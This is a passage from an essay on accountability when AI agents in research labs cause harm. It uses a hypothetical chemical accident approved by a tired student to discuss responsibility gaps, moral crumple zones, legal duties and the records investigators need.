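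An order from an agent should also name the person responsible for it. Google's researchers didn't vet the short strands that their agents ordered for the aptamer project, and skipping that check would be worrying with a longer gene. A supplier could ask whether an agent wrote the order and who has reviewed it, but it would still rely on the customer to answer honestly. Endy thinks suitable rules are achievable if governments prioritize them well before a disaster.

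### Ten seconds to decide

Suppose an AI agent asks a graduate student on night duty to approve rinsing a vessel with acetone. The screen shows the command and the agent's explanation, but not that the previous run left concentrated nitric acid in the vessel. The student, who has answered dozens of routine requests since midnight, looks at this one for ten seconds and approves it. The vessel bursts and injures a cleaner.

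Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) warn of a "responsibility gap" in science. According to The Hastings Center's summary of their essay, *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research*, heavy reliance on AI may leave no clear human responsible when an error causes harm. In this case, the student trusted the agent, the head of the laboratory trusted the student, and the software company had never heard of the vessel. Each can plausibly blame somebody else, and punishing the agent makes no sense.

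The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even when they had little control, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open but a light in the control room showed only that the command to close it had been sent.

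The student could easily become a moral crumple zone, because the student's is the only name beside "approved" in the log. Yet people usually deserve blame only if they could have known about the danger and had a fair chance to prevent it. The student could have denied the request but had no evidence that would have justified doing so. If the screen had shown the vessel's history, or if the student had been trained to look it up before every rinse, approving the request would have been much harder to excuse.

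The responsibility gap also gets smaller when an investigator looks at the decisions made before those ten seconds. People designed a screen that left out the vessel's contents, decided that one tired student could judge every request, and allowed the agent to rinse a vessel without a check for incompatible chemicals. They had weeks to think about what could go wrong, and the danger of mixing acetone with nitric acid is well known.

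If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, there may be nobody to blame for it. The law can still make an organisation pay for the harm without a finding of blame, as workers' compensation already does for many workplace injuries.

The law also puts much of the duty on organisations. OSHA's laboratory standard places duties on the employer. Where the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation would struggle to show that an exhausted student with only half the evidence met those requirements.

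Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research institutions may need specialists in validating AI-assisted work. Such a specialist could have recognised that the vessel's history was missing, but without enough time or the power to halt a run, they would take the blame for errors they couldn't prevent. The essay also suggests strict limits on automating some decisions, such as funding awards. These limits are reasonable where nobody can review the work properly. The physicians in Utah's acne pilot, for example, can't fairly be held responsible for prescriptions that never appear in their weekly sample.

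### What an investigator would need

An investigator can't tell from an entry that reads "approved, 03:12" whether the student was careless or never had a chance to judge the action properly. The investigator would need several other records to find out.

| What the investigator wants to know | Useful record | Who might be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| What could the reviewer have known? | A copy of the screen as it appeared | The reviewer, or whoever designed the screen |
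| Did the reviewer have a fair chance to refuse? | Time taken, number of requests that night, training, instructions from managers | The reviewer or a manager |
| Was the action within the agent's limits? | The limits at the time, and the name of anyone who changed them | Whoever set or changed the limits |
| Why did the agent request it? | The model version, its instructions and the data it received | The developer, or whoever supplied wrong data |
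| Why did the software allow it? | The result of each check and the data behind it | Whoever designed or maintained the checks |
| What did the machine do? | The instrument's own log and camera images | The manufacturer, or whoever maintained the machine |

The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of these records. The log should also record the reviewer's workload alongside the response time, because a ten-second response looks negligent by itself, but less so if the student had 80 requests to answer and a manager who complained about idle equipment.

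Drug companies have a useful model in 21 CFR Part 11, a US rule on electronic records that Cong mentions as an existing safeguard. The rule requires electronic signatures to show who signed, when, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. A laboratory could also ask reviewers to state whether they are vouching for the idea, for the agent's ability to carry it out, or only for its permission to use the equipment. Cong thinks it is still unclear how companies should report an AI's part in an experiment to regulators.

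The Machinery Regulation requires records of safety-related decisions to be kept for at least one year, and logs of interventions and safety software versions for at least five. Both are kept only so that a manufacturer can prove to the authorities that a machine complies, so an injured cleaner couldn't count on using them. A laboratory that wants to learn from its accidents will need to keep fuller records.

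With a copy of the screen, the investigator could also run what safety specialists call a substitution test. They would show the same request to several other qualified people, mixed in with ordinary requests, and give them as much time to answer as the student had. If most of them also approved it, replacing the student would do little to prevent another accident, and the laboratory should change the screen instead.
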